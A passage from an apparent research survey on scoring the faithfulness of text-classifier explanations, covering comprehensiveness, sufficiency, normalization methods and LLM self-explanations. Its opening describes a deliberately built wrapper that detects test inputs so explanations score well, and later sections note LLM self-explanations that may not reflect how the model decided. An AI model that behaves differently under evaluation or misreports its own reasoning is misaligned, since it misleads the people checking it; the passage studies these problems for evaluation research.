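The classifier's F1 stayed at 92.4, and the predictions and highlights for complete reviews did not change. Yet random highlights with the wrapper scored better on both metrics than any real method without it. An imperfect detector was enough, identifying the type of text correctly in 85% of cases for random highlights and in 91% to 94% for the other methods. On two other datasets, FEVER and MultiRC, some wrapped classifiers lost up to 1.5 points of F1, presumably because the detector mistook some complete texts for test inputs.

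The scores accurately measure how much confidence the wrapped classifier loses when the highlighted words are removed. But the metrics rely on a connection between how a classifier behaves on incomplete texts and how it classifies complete ones, and in this classifier the two are unrelated. A high score therefore doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful, especially if the people reporting it also built the classifier and knew how others would test it.

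The experiment does not show that ordinary classifiers get misleading scores. Its detector was built deliberately, and normal training does not reward a classifier for treating rationales as a signal. The risk is greater when training directly rewards high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because a classifier could learn a milder version of the same behavior without anyone intending it.

Masked training helps when a classifier has no wrapper, because it teaches the classifier to treat a fragment as evidence about the label. It offers little protection against a dishonest developer, who could just as easily put the wrapper around a classifier trained this way. Evaluators can rule out the wrapper only if they train the classifier themselves. Scoring random highlights on the same model might reveal a crude wrapper, but a detector trained to recognise only one method's highlights could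 leave the random scores looking normal.

Another possible defence is to test rationales with a model other than the submitted classifier. In EVAL-X, the evaluator trains a separate model on randomly masked texts and checks whether that model can predict the correct label from the rationale alone. This is meant to catch select-then-predict models that signal the label through which words they select.

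Hsia and colleagues defeated this method too. They used the classifier only to get a predicted label, then highlighted the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten highlighted words, EVAL-X's model predicted the correct label for 83.7% of the reviews, compared with 92.5% for the original classifier on complete reviews. This passed the test, which they took to allow a drop of up to 10%. With 100 words, accuracy rose to 92.4%.

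The highlighted words in this experiment were real evidence about the label, so EVAL-X's model correctly rated them as informative. But the original classifier may not have used those words, just as it may not have used words highlighted from a fixed list of insults.

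## Comparing scores between different classifiers

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can mislead even when nobody has tampered with a classifier, because the best and worst possible scores differ between classifiers. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2025) searched for the highest comprehensiveness that any ordering of the words could reach on short Yelp reviews. This maximum averaged about 0.3 for a RoBERTa classifier trained on film reviews and about 0.8 for a BERT classifier trained on Yelp reviews. A comprehensiveness of 0.25 is therefore close to the best possible for the RoBERTa classifier but poor for the BERT classifier.

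### Correct explanations with different scores

Edin and colleagues demonstrate the problem with two models so simple that their correct attribution scores are obvious. Each model reads four words, and xᵢ is 1 if word i is present and 0 if it is missing:

first model = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

second model = 0.0x₁ + 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both classifiers output 1.0 for the full text and 0 for an empty one, and the correct attribution scores are their weights. Edin and colleagues compute AOPC by removing one word at a time until none is left and averaging the drops in the output. They remove the most important word first for comprehensiveness and the least important first for sufficiency. In the sufficiency test, the model therefore receives the top three words, then the top two, then the top one, then nothing.

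| Words removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, most important first | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| First model, least important first | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Second model, most important first | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Second model, least important first | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.35 |

Both explanations are perfectly correct, but the second model scores better on both metrics (0.90 and 0.35, against 0.75 and 0.50) only because it relies on fewer words.

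A wrong explanation can even get a higher raw score than a correct explanation of another model. Suppose a method reverses the order of the second model's two most important words, ranking the word with weight 0.2 above the word with weight 0.7. The falls are then 0.2, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and comprehensiveness is 0.775, which is still higher than the 0.75 for a perfect explanation of the first model.

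Relying on few words may be a good property, since a short highlight can then cover most of the decision. Edin and colleagues think evaluators should measure this property separately, using entropy, which is lower when the model's output depends on fewer words. For weights wᵢ that add up to 1, entropy is −Σ wᵢ log₂ wᵢ, which gives 1.85 bits for the first model and 1.16 bits for the second.

### Words that act together

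Interactions between words also change the limits. Edin and colleagues' other two models combine the words in pairs:

OR model = 0.7(x₁ or x₂) + 0.3(x₃ or x₄)

AND model = 0.7(x₁ and x₂) + 0.3(x₃ and x₄)

The OR model resembles a classifier reading a review with two words of praise, either of which is enough. The AND model resembles one reading a phrase such as "not good", where removing either word changes the meaning. With four words there are only 24 orderings, so it is easy to check them all:

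| Model | Lowest AOPC (best sufficiency) | Highest AOPC (best comprehensiveness) | Average over all orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| First linear model | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Second linear model | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.625 |
| OR model | 0.325 | 0.60 | 0.417 |
| AND model | 0.65 | 0.925 | 0.833 |

The worst possible explanation of the AND model has a comprehensiveness of 0.65, which is higher than that of the best possible explanation of the OR model.

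The OR model also has no ranking that reaches both of its limits. Comprehensiveness is highest when x₁ and x₂ are the top two words, because the output falls only once both are removed. Sufficiency is best when the top two words come from different pairs, as in a ranking that begins x₂, x₄, x₃, x₁, but the comprehensiveness of that ranking is 0.325, the lowest possible. When a text contains redundant evidence, even an ideal explanation may have to score badly on one of the two metrics.

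### Dividing by the response to an empty text

Carton and colleagues correct for one difference between classifiers, which is how much they respond to the text at all. They define the null difference as the fall in the predicted class's probability when the classifier gets an empty text:

n = max(0, m(x)_j − m(empty text)_j)

They use a version of sufficiency in which higher is better. After conversion, both of their corrections are the same division:

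normalized comprehensiveness = comprehensiveness / n

normalized sufficiency = sufficiency / n

They then clip the results to between 0 and 1. In the film review example, comprehensiveness was 0.55 and sufficiency was 0.10. If the classifier gives "positive" a probability of 0.50 for an empty text, n is 0.40. Normalized sufficiency is then 0.25, and normalized comprehensiveness is 1.38, which is clipped to 1. It exceeds 1 because the remaining word "dull" lowers the probability of "positive" below the 0.50 for an empty text.

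The correction matters most for classes that a classifier predicts by default. One of Carton and colleagues' Wikipedia comments reads "makes sense . have a good one ." Annotators found no attack to mark in it, so its human rationale is empty. The classifier already predicts "no attack" for an empty text, and its confidence fell by just 0.029 when it received only the rationale. The null difference for this comment is also 0.029, so normalized sufficiency is 1, the worst possible score, although sufficiency looks almost perfect without the correction. Comprehensiveness is 0 either way.

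Normalization can also show whether a gap between classes comes from the classifier's default prediction. On FEVER, removing the human rationale seemed to matter more for refuted claims than for supported ones before normalization. Normalizing made the scores for the two classes about equal, which suggests that the classifier leaned towards "supports" when it had no evidence. Similar gaps on Movie Reviews and MultiRC remained, so they must have another cause.

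Carton and colleagues also compared four kinds of classifier. On five of six datasets, human rationales had worse raw sufficiency with RoBERTa, the most accurate of the four, than with much simpler models. Normalization corrected this pattern but, oddly, gave a logistic regression model very good scores on both metrics for SST, a set of sentences from film reviews. This happened because the model's probabilities were often between 0.5 and 0.7 and its null differences were small. As with the soft metrics, a small denominator produces large scores. These scores can be correct, since the removed words may account for most of the model's small response, but chance fluctuations affect them more.

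For some texts the null difference is zero, because the classifier is at least as confident on an empty text as on the full one. Evaluators have to leave these texts out and should report how many they excluded. The null difference may also be unreliable for other texts, because an empty text is an extreme out-of-distribution input.

The larger limitation is that dividing by the null difference does not help with the four toy models. Their outputs all fall from 1.0 to 0 on an empty text, so n is 1 and their scores do not change. The division corrects for the size of a classifier's response, but not for how many words contribute to it or how those words interact.

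### Rescaling between the worst and best orderings

Edin and colleagues' solution, Normalized AOPC, places each score between the lowest and highest that any ordering of the words could get for that classifier and text:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lower limit) / (upper limit − lower limit)

This is the formula in the paper's algorithm. The equation in the paper's main text subtracts the upper limit in the numerator instead. That is probably a misprint, because the equation would give the best ordering for comprehensiveness a score of 0 and the worst a score of −1, and the published scores are positive.

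For the correct explanation of the first linear model, normalized comprehensiveness is (0.75 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 1 and normalized sufficiency is (0.50 − 0.50) / 0.25 = 0. The second model also gets 1 and 0, so normalization removes the unfair difference. The explanation with two words swapped falls from 0.775 to (0.775 − 0.35) / 0.55 = 0.77 and no longer scores higher than a correct one.

Normalization gives the classifiers the same score limits but not the same average score for a random ordering. A random ordering averages 0.50 on both linear models, 0.33 on the OR model and 0.67 on the AND model. A normalized comprehensiveness of 0.60 is therefore well above chance on the OR model and below chance on the AND model. Evaluators still need a random baseline for each classifier.

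Trying every ordering of the words finds the limits exactly. A text of 12 words has about 479 million orderings, but the classifier's output depends only on which words are missing, so a program that stores the outputs needs to run the classifier only 2¹² = 4,096 times. A text of 20 words would need about a million runs, which is too slow for most purposes.

The faster method is a beam search, which Edin and colleagues adapted from Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*. It works because AOPC depends only on the order of the words and is a sum over steps, so a program can build a good ordering one word at a time. To find the upper limit, it would:

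1. remove each word on its own and record the fall in the output
2. keep the B orderings with the largest total fall, where B is the beam size
3. extend each of these with every remaining word and add the new fall to its total
4. repeat the second and third steps until no words are left.

For the lower limit, it keeps the orderings with the smallest totals.

A narrow beam can miss the limit when words act together. On the OR model, removing any single word has no effect, so all four words tie in the first step. If the beam size is 1 and the search happens to remove x₃ first, it will remove x₄ next and end with an upper limit of 0.40 instead of 0.60. The best ordering would then get a normalized score of (0.60 − 0.325) / (0.40 − 0.325) = 3.7. A beam size of 3 avoids this, because at least one of the three orderings it keeps must start with x₁ or x₂. A score outside the range from 0 to 1 means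 the beam was too small. Edin and colleagues start with a beam size of 1 and double it until two doublings in a row barely change the limits.

The limits have to be computed with the same version of AOPC as the scores. Limits from a search that removes every word don't apply to scores computed by removing only the top 1% to 50% of tokens, as in ERASER.

The upper limit also may not represent a perfectly faithful explanation. Zhou and Shah applied their search to a RoBERTa sentiment classifier, looking for the ordering with the largest difference between comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The ordering it found scored 0.740 on comprehensiveness and 0.020 on sufficiency, compared with 0.682 and 0.033 for LIME and 0.218 and 0.212 for random scores. The search may have scored better because it finds odd fragments that have a disproportionate effect on the classifier's output.

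To test this, Zhou and Shah added random noise to the rankings, reasoning that an ordering built on such accidents would quickly lose its advantage. The comprehensiveness of the search's ordering fell slightly faster than the other methods' but stayed higher even after many words had changed places. They conclude that the search overfits slightly at most. However, they tested only one classifier, and Hase and colleagues' random search suggests that ordinary classifiers can be very sensitive to particular fragments. If such fragments raise the upper limit, a faithful explanation will score below 1, possibly by different amounts on different classifiers.

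### How much normalization changes the results

Edin and colleagues used eight attribution methods to test twelve public classifiers based on BERT, RoBERTa, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 (an early OpenAI language model). They compared six classifiers on each of three review datasets (Yelp, IMDB and SST-2), three on AG-News, which contains news items to sort by topic, and three on SNLI, which contains sentence pairs.

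The correction had a large effect on Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. These are some of the comprehensiveness scores for DecompX, an attribution method that tracks each token's contribution through all the layers of the network:

| Classifier | Raw | Normalized, all orderings |
|---|---|---|
| BERT trained on Yelp | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| BERT trained on IMDB | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa trained on IMDB | 0.23 | 0.61 |

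The two BERT classifiers swap places in the ranking, and RoBERTa's score rises from just over a third of the highest score to almost three-quarters. With a beam size of 5, the normalized comprehensiveness scores differed from the exact ones by at most about 0.04.

For longer texts, Edin and colleagues measured how similar the raw and normalized rankings were with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones:

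| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, ranking classifiers | Comprehensiveness, ranking methods | Sufficiency, ranking classifiers | Sufficiency, ranking methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.72 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

According to the paper, normalization consistently changes the ranking of classifiers more than the ranking of attribution methods. This is true in nine of the ten comparisons, although comprehensiveness on SST-2 is almost a tie. The exception is sufficiency on SNLI, where normalization did not change the ranking of the three classifiers.

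The coefficients also show that the effect is often modest. If there are no ties, a coefficient of 0.87 means that about 6.5% of pairs changed order, or roughly one of the 15 pairs among six classifiers. Comprehensiveness rankings were therefore nearly the same with or without normalization on all three review datasets. Sufficiency rankings changed more, but some of those scores were very close together. For example, raw sufficiency with DecompX on Yelp ranged only from −0.01 to 0.05 across the six classifiers. The lowest coefficient, 0.25 on AG-News, is based on only three classifiers.

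Edin and colleagues suggest that normalization matters less for long texts because most of their words have no effect on the prediction. If a classifier uses five words out of 200, a good method removes all five almost immediately. The other 195 steps show the same fall, so the order of the five hardly affects the average.

Some differences between classifiers remain after normalization. On the longer Yelp reviews, DecompX had a raw comprehensiveness of 0.63 for BERT trained on IMDB and 0.29 for RoBERTa trained on the same data. The normalized scores were 0.75 and 0.44, so the gap only narrowed from 0.34 to 0.31. Edin and colleagues suspect that the simplifying assumptions of current attribution methods don't hold for RoBERTa's internal workings, but they have not tested this.

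Normalization also cannot correct for an unsuitable way of removing tokens. GPT-2 has no mask token, so Edin and colleagues replaced removed tokens with the end-of-text marker. With LIME on SNLI, GPT-2 had a seemingly good normalized comprehensiveness of 0.62, but its normalized sufficiency was 0.61, so removing the supposedly most important words first did hardly more damage than starting with the least important. Edin and colleagues think the marker probably disrupted GPT-2's predictions wherever it appeared.

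### When to normalize

For a text of N tokens, ordinary AOPC takes N runs of the classifier, while the beam search takes about B × N², where B is the beam size. With a beam size of 5, a 100-token text needs about 50,000 runs, which took Edin and colleagues around a minute with BERT on an A100, a data-centre GPU. A 512-token text took about ten minutes, so a thousand texts of that length would take about a week for each classifier. AG-News needed a beam size of 1,000, possibly because its classifiers respond only when several words are removed together. A typical 37-word item then takes about 1.4 million runs, about as many as a 512-token text with a beam size of 5. An evaluator can save the limits for each text and reuse them for every attribution method.

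The null difference needs only one extra run per text, so it is the realistic choice for large models. Tropeano and colleagues used raw scores to compare language models before and after pruning. They had 136,000 combinations of text and model version, so adding the null difference would have taken 136,000 runs, while a beam search on texts of 100 tokens would have taken almost seven billion. The null difference would have helped to test their suggestion that lower confidence caused part of the apparent loss of faithfulness.

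An evaluator can usually skip normalization when ranking attribution methods on one classifier, with the same texts and the same way of removing tokens. For a single text, normalization subtracts the same number from every method's score and divides by the same positive number, so the ranking cannot change. The ranking by average score over several texts can change, because normalization gives more weight to texts with a narrow range. Suppose one text has limits of 0 and 1 and another has limits of 0 and 0.2. Method A scores 0.60 and 0.10 on them, and method B scores 0.50 and 0.15. Method A has the higher raw average (0.35 against 0.33), but method B has the higher normalized average (0.63 against 0.55). This explains why the coefficients for attribution methods are below 1. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few models and tasks to be sure that this exception always holds,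 so skipping normalization is safest when one method has a clear lead.

They recommend normalizing scores for every comparison between classifiers, even between two that differ only in the random seed used in training. They did not test classifiers that differ only in seed, but Carton and colleagues' results make the need for normalization there plausible. RoBERTa's scores kept changing during training after its accuracy had levelled off, even with the null-difference correction. Normalizing the scores of one trained copy of each classifier is therefore not enough to compare two training methods, and an evaluator should train several copies of each.

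The same rule applies when comparing a classifier before and after retraining it to improve its explanations. Edin and colleagues list eleven published studies that compared raw scores between models, including Hase and colleagues' work on masked training. They did not repeat any of these studies with normalized scores, so it is unclear how many of the conclusions would change.

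## Reading scores that disagree

These scores often rank explanations differently, which does not always indicate an error. Even comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are both meant to measure faithfulness, can rank two rationales for the same prediction in opposite orders when the classifier and the code are working properly.

### Comprehensiveness against sufficiency

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this with a classifier that reads four words. It gives the predicted class a probability of 1.00 for the full text and 0 for an empty text or any single word, and adding a word never lowers the probability. These are its results for three possible rationales:

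| Rationale | Probability with only these words | Probability without them | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words 2 and 3 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Words 3 and 4 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Words 1 and 2 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

Words 2 and 3 have the best sufficiency, while words 3 and 4 have the best comprehensiveness, at 0.95. That score is high because the remaining words, 1 and 2, are nearly useless as a pair, so it is little evidence of how well words 3 and 4 work by themselves.

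The third rationale comes from infidelity, a measure that compares attribution scores with the measured effects of changing the input. In this example, the change is removing a single word, which lowers the probability by 0.60 for word 1, 0.15 for word 2, 0.10 for word 3 and 0.05 for word 4. A method that outputs exactly these numbers has a perfect infidelity of 0, but its top two words, 1 and 2, have the worst sufficiency and comprehensiveness in the table.

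None of this could happen if each word made a fixed, separate contribution to the probability. In that case, whatever the rationale does not contribute must come from the rest of the text:

m(r)_j + m(x \ r)_j = m(x)_j + m(empty text)_j

Substituting this into the definitions of the two scores gives

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = m(x)_j − m(empty text)_j

If each word added a fixed amount to the classifier's score, comprehensiveness and sufficiency would sum to the null difference, which is the same for every rationale of a given text. A rationale with higher comprehensiveness would have lower sufficiency by the same amount, so the two scores would always rank rationales the same way. When they disagree, either the words interact or the classifier is responding oddly to fragments of text.

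The sum also suggests how the words interact. Suppose either of two words of praise in a review is enough for a probability of 1, and the rationale contains one of them. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are both 0, so the sum is below the null difference of 1. If the prediction requires both words, as with "not good", a rationale with only one scores 1 on both metrics, and the sum is 2. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, the sums are 1.40, 1.65 and 1.65, which indicates that the words depend on each other.

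This check needs only one extra run per text, but it can mislead when probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Suppose a classifier gives 0.50 to an empty text, 0.88 to either of two phrases alone and 0.98 to both. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness are then both 0.10, and their sum of 0.20 is well below the null difference of 0.48. The phrases look redundant, but each adds 2 to the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), whether or not the other is present. Repeating the calculation with log-odds would show that the phrases contribute independently.

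A rationale with good sufficiency and poor comprehensiveness may be correct but incomplete, because the text contains other evidence. A rationale with good comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency probably includes words the classifier depends on but omits others it uses with them. Either way, the evaluator can lengthen the rationale and see whether the weaker score improves.

### Fidelity curves

Carton and colleagues look for the same interactions by moving randomly chosen words from a rationale to the rest of the text. They increase the share of words moved from 0% to 100% in steps of 5%. At each step they recompute both scores, normalize them by the null difference, and average them over several trials. They call the results fidelity curves.

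A small calculation shows what to expect. Suppose that each word in the rationale has a one-in-two chance of removal, and that the rest of the text contains no evidence:

| Rationale | Chance that the remaining words are still sufficient | Chance that the rest of the text is still insufficient |
|---|---|---|
| Two words, either of which is enough | 75% | 25% |
| Two words, both needed | 25% | 75% |
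| One decisive word | 50% | 50% |
| One decisive word and nine irrelevant ones | 50% | 50% |

When words are redundant, sufficiency worsens slowly and comprehensiveness falls fast, because returning a single word to the text is enough to restore the prediction. Dependent words produce the opposite pattern. Carton and colleagues interpret the curves the same way.

They also expect irrelevant words to slow the decline of both scores, but the last row contradicts this. Removing half of ten words at random removes the decisive word half of the time, as if the other nine were not there. Fidelity curves can therefore detect redundancy and dependence, but probably not irrelevant words.

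They applied the method to human rationales, using RoBERTa classifiers. The rationales for film reviews, for the shorter SST sentences and for personal attacks in Wikipedia comments showed redundancy. This is unsurprising for film reviews, since critics usually repeat their verdict several times. The rationales for e-SNLI and MultiRC showed dependence. MultiRC was designed so that answering each question requires information from several sentences.

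On FEVER, both scores worsened quickly. Carton and colleagues attribute the fall in comprehensiveness to irrelevant words, although their guide to the curves lists two fast declines as a sign of a concise rationale. The calculation above suggests that the curves cannot show which interpretation is right.

### Agreement that looks like a trade-off

Correlations between comprehensiveness and sufficiency are easy to misread because lower sufficiency is better. Muscato and colleagues correlated their metrics across ten hate speech classifiers trained on HateXplain and nine trained on HateBRXplain. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency correlated at −0.52 on the first dataset and −0.74 on the second, which means that classifiers with better comprehensiveness also tended to have better sufficiency. Muscato and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, but a trade-off would produce a positive correlation.

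The evidence that comprehensiveness and sufficiency agree is weak on HateXplain. With only ten classifiers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation of −0.52 runs from about −0.87 to 0.16. The result also depends on a single classifier, which had the worst score on both metrics (0.260 for comprehensiveness and 0.293 for sufficiency). Without it, the correlation is about 0.19. On HateBRXplain, the correlation stays at −0.60 or stronger when any one classifier is left out.

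Ordinary sufficiency and soft sufficiency, which keeps more of a token the higher its attention weight, correlate at −0.46 on HateXplain and −0.21 on HateBRXplain. Lower is better for both, so the negative correlations mean that the two metrics tend to rank the classifiers in opposite orders. This may be partly because soft sufficiency is sensitive to the size of the attention weights.

Plausibility and faithfulness scores can also conflict. On HateXplain, classifiers whose attention better matched human highlights (higher AUPRC) tended to have worse (higher) soft sufficiency, with a correlation of 0.57 between the two scores. This mostly reflects a difference between two training methods. One produced AUPRC scores of 0.68 to 0.80 and soft sufficiency of 0.23 to 0.34, while the other produced AUPRC scores of 0.24 to 0.75 and soft sufficiency of 0.09 to 0.20. On HateBRXplain the correlation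 was −0.11, so the conflict doesn't seem to be general.

### Faithfulness against plausibility

Conflicts of this kind are easier to interpret when the classifier stays the same and only the explanation method changes. DeYoung and colleagues made such a comparison on all seven ERASER datasets. The table shows AUPRC, which measures agreement with people, and comprehensiveness averaged over several rationale lengths:

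| Dataset | AUPRC, attention | AUPRC, LIME | AUPRC, random | Comprehensiveness, attention | Comprehensiveness, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 0.506 | 0.014 | 0.014 | −0.002 | 0.006 |
| BoolQ | 0.525 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.010 | 0.028 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.417 | 0.280 | 0.259 | 0.129 | 0.187 |
| FEVER | 0.235 | 0.291 | 0.244 | 0.037 | 0.212 |
| MultiRC | 0.244 | 0.208 | 0.186 | 0.036 | 0.213 |
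| CoS-E | 0.606 | 0.544 | 0.594 | 0.080 | 0.223 |
| e-SNLI | 0.395 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.105 | 0.437 |

On five of the seven datasets, attention agreed better with people, while LIME had higher comprehensiveness. LIME also had better sufficiency on all seven, though only narrowly on Movie Reviews (0.093 against 0.097). DeYoung and colleagues take this as support for earlier findings that attention gives plausible but not faithful explanations.

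That is a reasonable reading, but LIME and the comprehensiveness test both delete words, so some of LIME's lead may come from predicting how the classifier reacts to damaged texts. Repeating the test with mask tokens or blocked attention would show how much of the lead depends on deletion.

The classifier may also use only a few of the words that people mark. If annotators highlighted 80 words in a film review and the classifier relied on five of them, a perfectly faithful method would have no basis for ranking the other 75 above the rest of the text. Its AUPRC would be low even though annotators had marked all of its top five words. An evaluator can check for this by measuring precision among the top-ranked words. If that is also low, the classifier may be relying on something unrelated to the task, and the top-ranked words are worth reading.

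FEVER and e-SNLI are the exceptions, since LIME did better on both AUPRC and comprehensiveness for these datasets. On FEVER, attention did no better than random scores. Its AUPRC was slightly lower, its comprehensiveness was almost the same (0.037 against 0.034) and its sufficiency was identical (0.122). On e-SNLI, where the classifier did its task very well, LIME's scores suggest that the classifier relied on much of the same evidence as people did, in which case an explanation can be both faithful and plausible.

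The results for Evidence Inference and BoolQ are the most worrying. Attention was far better than chance at picking out the passages that people had marked, yet removing its top-ranked tokens hardly changed the classifiers' confidence. The classifiers were also poor at their tasks. Someone who saw only the highlights might conclude that the classifiers had understood the documents.

### Human highlights scored as if they were a model's

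Another way to compare the two families of metrics is to score the human highlights for faithfulness. If the highlights were the right answer for both plausibility and faithfulness, they would score well. Carton and colleagues tested this on six datasets (the film reviews, MultiRC, FEVER and e-SNLI from ERASER, plus SST and the Wikipedia comments) with logistic regression, a random forest, an LSTM (an older kind of neural network), and RoBERTa.

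With RoBERTa, removing the human highlights lowered the predicted class's probability by about 0.3 to 0.5 on average, depending on the dataset, but the classifier usually kept much of its confidence. Keeping only the highlights lowered the probability by 0.23 on e-SNLI and 0.15 on MultiRC. The film reviews had the second-highest comprehensiveness even though their annotators weren't trying to mark all the evidence, so the instructions given to annotators are a poor predictor of the score.

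Bad scores can have different causes, as examples from Carton and colleagues show. For a FEVER claim that the album *No Way Out* came out in 1997, the annotators highlighted the release date but not the album's title, and the classifier lost almost all its confidence when it saw only the highlights (a sufficiency of 0.995). The annotators were at fault, because a person could not have verified the claim from those words either. By contrast, in a Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotators marked only one. The classifier lost no confidence when it saw only the marked attack (a sufficiency of 0), but it also lost almost none when that attack was removed (a comprehensiveness of 0.001), because the other attack was still there.

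In an e-SNLI example, a man "sits" on a couch in one sentence and is "laying down" on it in the other. The annotators marked "sits" and "laying", which are enough for a person to see the contradiction. For the classifier, these words had a sufficiency of 0.998 and a comprehensiveness of 0.999, so it needed both the words and their context. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's failure to learn that the two verbs conflict. Another possible cause is that a text of only two verbs was unlike anything in its training data.

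To separate these causes, they trained RoBERTa on full texts and measured its accuracy on full texts and on the human highlights alone, then trained and tested a new classifier on highlights alone. On four of the six datasets, at least one of the two tests on highlights gave higher accuracy than the full text. Training on highlights improved accuracy on highlights for four datasets, significantly so on e-SNLI, so some of the poor sufficiency scores came from unfamiliar input rather than missing evidence.

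Accuracy and sufficiency also disagreed. On MultiRC, RoBERTa was more accurate when it read only the highlights, even though its confidence in its original predictions fell by 0.15 on average. On SST, sufficiency was nearly the same, but accuracy fell. The two can disagree because sufficiency measures the drop in the probability of the class the classifier originally predicted, even if that class was wrong. If a classifier wrongly labels a review negative with a probability of 0.70, and the highlights alone reduce that to 0.20, sufficiency is a poor 0.50 even though the classifier has corrected its mistake.

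Carton and colleagues conclude that, judged by accuracy, the human highlights were good for FEVER, MultiRC and the film reviews, mixed for e-SNLI, and poor for SST and the Wikipedia comments. The e-SNLI result needs some caution because, as DeYoung and colleagues explain, its annotators had to mark words in both sentences for a contradiction but could mark only the second sentence for a neutral pair. A classifier trained on the highlights could therefore infer the label partly from their position, much as a select-then-predict model can encode the label in its choice of words.

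*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) gives further evidence that the scores depend on the model. The study tested four small language models of 110 to 160 million parameters on six datasets, with three random seeds each. The average sufficiency of human rationales was positive overall for BERT and negative overall for ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type. This means that BERT tended to lose confidence without the surrounding words, while ModernBERT tended to gain it. Both models were tested on the same human rationales, so the difference must come from the models. The researchers propose reading sufficiency as the impact of the context rather than the quality of the rationale, which fits these results well.

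### Words that a language model names itself

A language model can also produce highlights when asked which words mattered. This requires no access to the model's internals, but the answer is itself generated text and may not describe how the model reached its decision. Researchers have scored these self-explanations for both faithfulness and plausibility and reached conflicting conclusions.

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) asked ChatGPT to classify the sentiment of film reviews and either score each word's importance or list the most important words. It compared these explanations with those from LIME and from removing one word at a time, using comprehensiveness, sufficiency and three related metrics. The methods often chose different words, but none was clearly the most faithful. ChatGPT also gave many words the same score, so the researchers had to break ties at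 random before removing words in order.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, give a more detailed picture. In the revised version of their study, they tested Gemma 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 3 and Mistral models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. The models first classified a text and then, if the answer was right, listed the words or passages that supported it. For a dataset of climate claims, they marked the evidence first and judged the claim afterwards. The table shows how well these highlights agreed with human ones, measured with Cohen's kappa:

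| Task | Average tokens per text | Kappa between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of English film review sentences | 21 | mostly 0.4–0.6 |
| News articles: physical and sexual violence against workers | 945 | 0.27–0.41 |
| News articles: excessive overtime | 945 | 0.21–0.48 |
| News articles: abusive working and living conditions | 945 | 0.19–0.27 |
| News articles: abuse of vulnerability | 945 | 0.12–0.17 |
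| Evidence for or against climate claims | 200 | 0.12–0.24 |

Agreement was lower where the evidence was harder to identify. Violence and overtime often come with telltale words such as "sexual" and "hours", but abuse of vulnerability has no such words. On the climate claims, human annotators had an average kappa of only 0.36 with each other, so the best model's 0.24 is less poor than it looks.

To test faithfulness, Brandl and Eberle masked the highlighted tokens step by step and measured how far the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative fell. They compared the model's self-explanations with human highlights and two attribution methods, Gradient×Input and layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the output back through the network's layers. Masking the words the model named in its self-explanations made this preference fall fastest early on, especially over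 the first 5% to 10% of tokens. Brandl and Eberle conclude that self-explanations can identify faithful rationales.

The comparison with the attribution methods was uneven, however. The models and the annotators had supplied unranked sets of words, so Brandl and Eberle ranked them by searching for the words whose masking most affected the model. The attribution methods used their own rankings. When the words the models chose were masked in random order, the steep early fall disappeared, so the search accounts for much of the self-explanations' apparent advantage. A fairer test would also apply the search to the attribution methods' top tokens. The comparison with human highlights is more even because both sets of words went through the same search, and there the self-explanations did at least as well.

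The attribution methods also gave high scores to structural tokens, such as the marker at the start of the input. These scores may be accurate, since a model can depend heavily on such a marker, but they do not help readers understand why an article received its label. The comparison would have been more useful if every method had scored only the article's words.

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, found that self-explanations were less faithful than attribution methods and did not always agree with people as well as those methods did. Further training on the classification task made attribution methods such as Gradient×Input agree considerably better with people, but did not do the same for self-explanations. We would expect this if the training changed which words the model relied on but not how it talks about them.

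Fayyaz and colleagues included misclassified texts, which Brandl and Eberle left out, and suggest that low accuracy may explain why earlier results were inconclusive. The difference in coverage matters because a model may give sensible evidence for correct labels but explain its mistakes poorly. This difference and the uneven ranking in Brandl and Eberle's test make the less favourable result somewhat more convincing. But neither study tested models close in size to the largest current ones, so the question is open for those.

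Two other approaches ask the model for a claim that is easier to check. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) asks the model for the words without which nobody could determine the sentiment, replaces them with "[REDACTED]", and has the model classify the text again. If the model can still determine the sentiment, the explanation was wrong. This is a yes-or-no version of comprehensiveness, but redundancy in the text doesn't excuse a failure, because the prompt asked for all the necessary words. The test assumes that the model understands what the redaction means.

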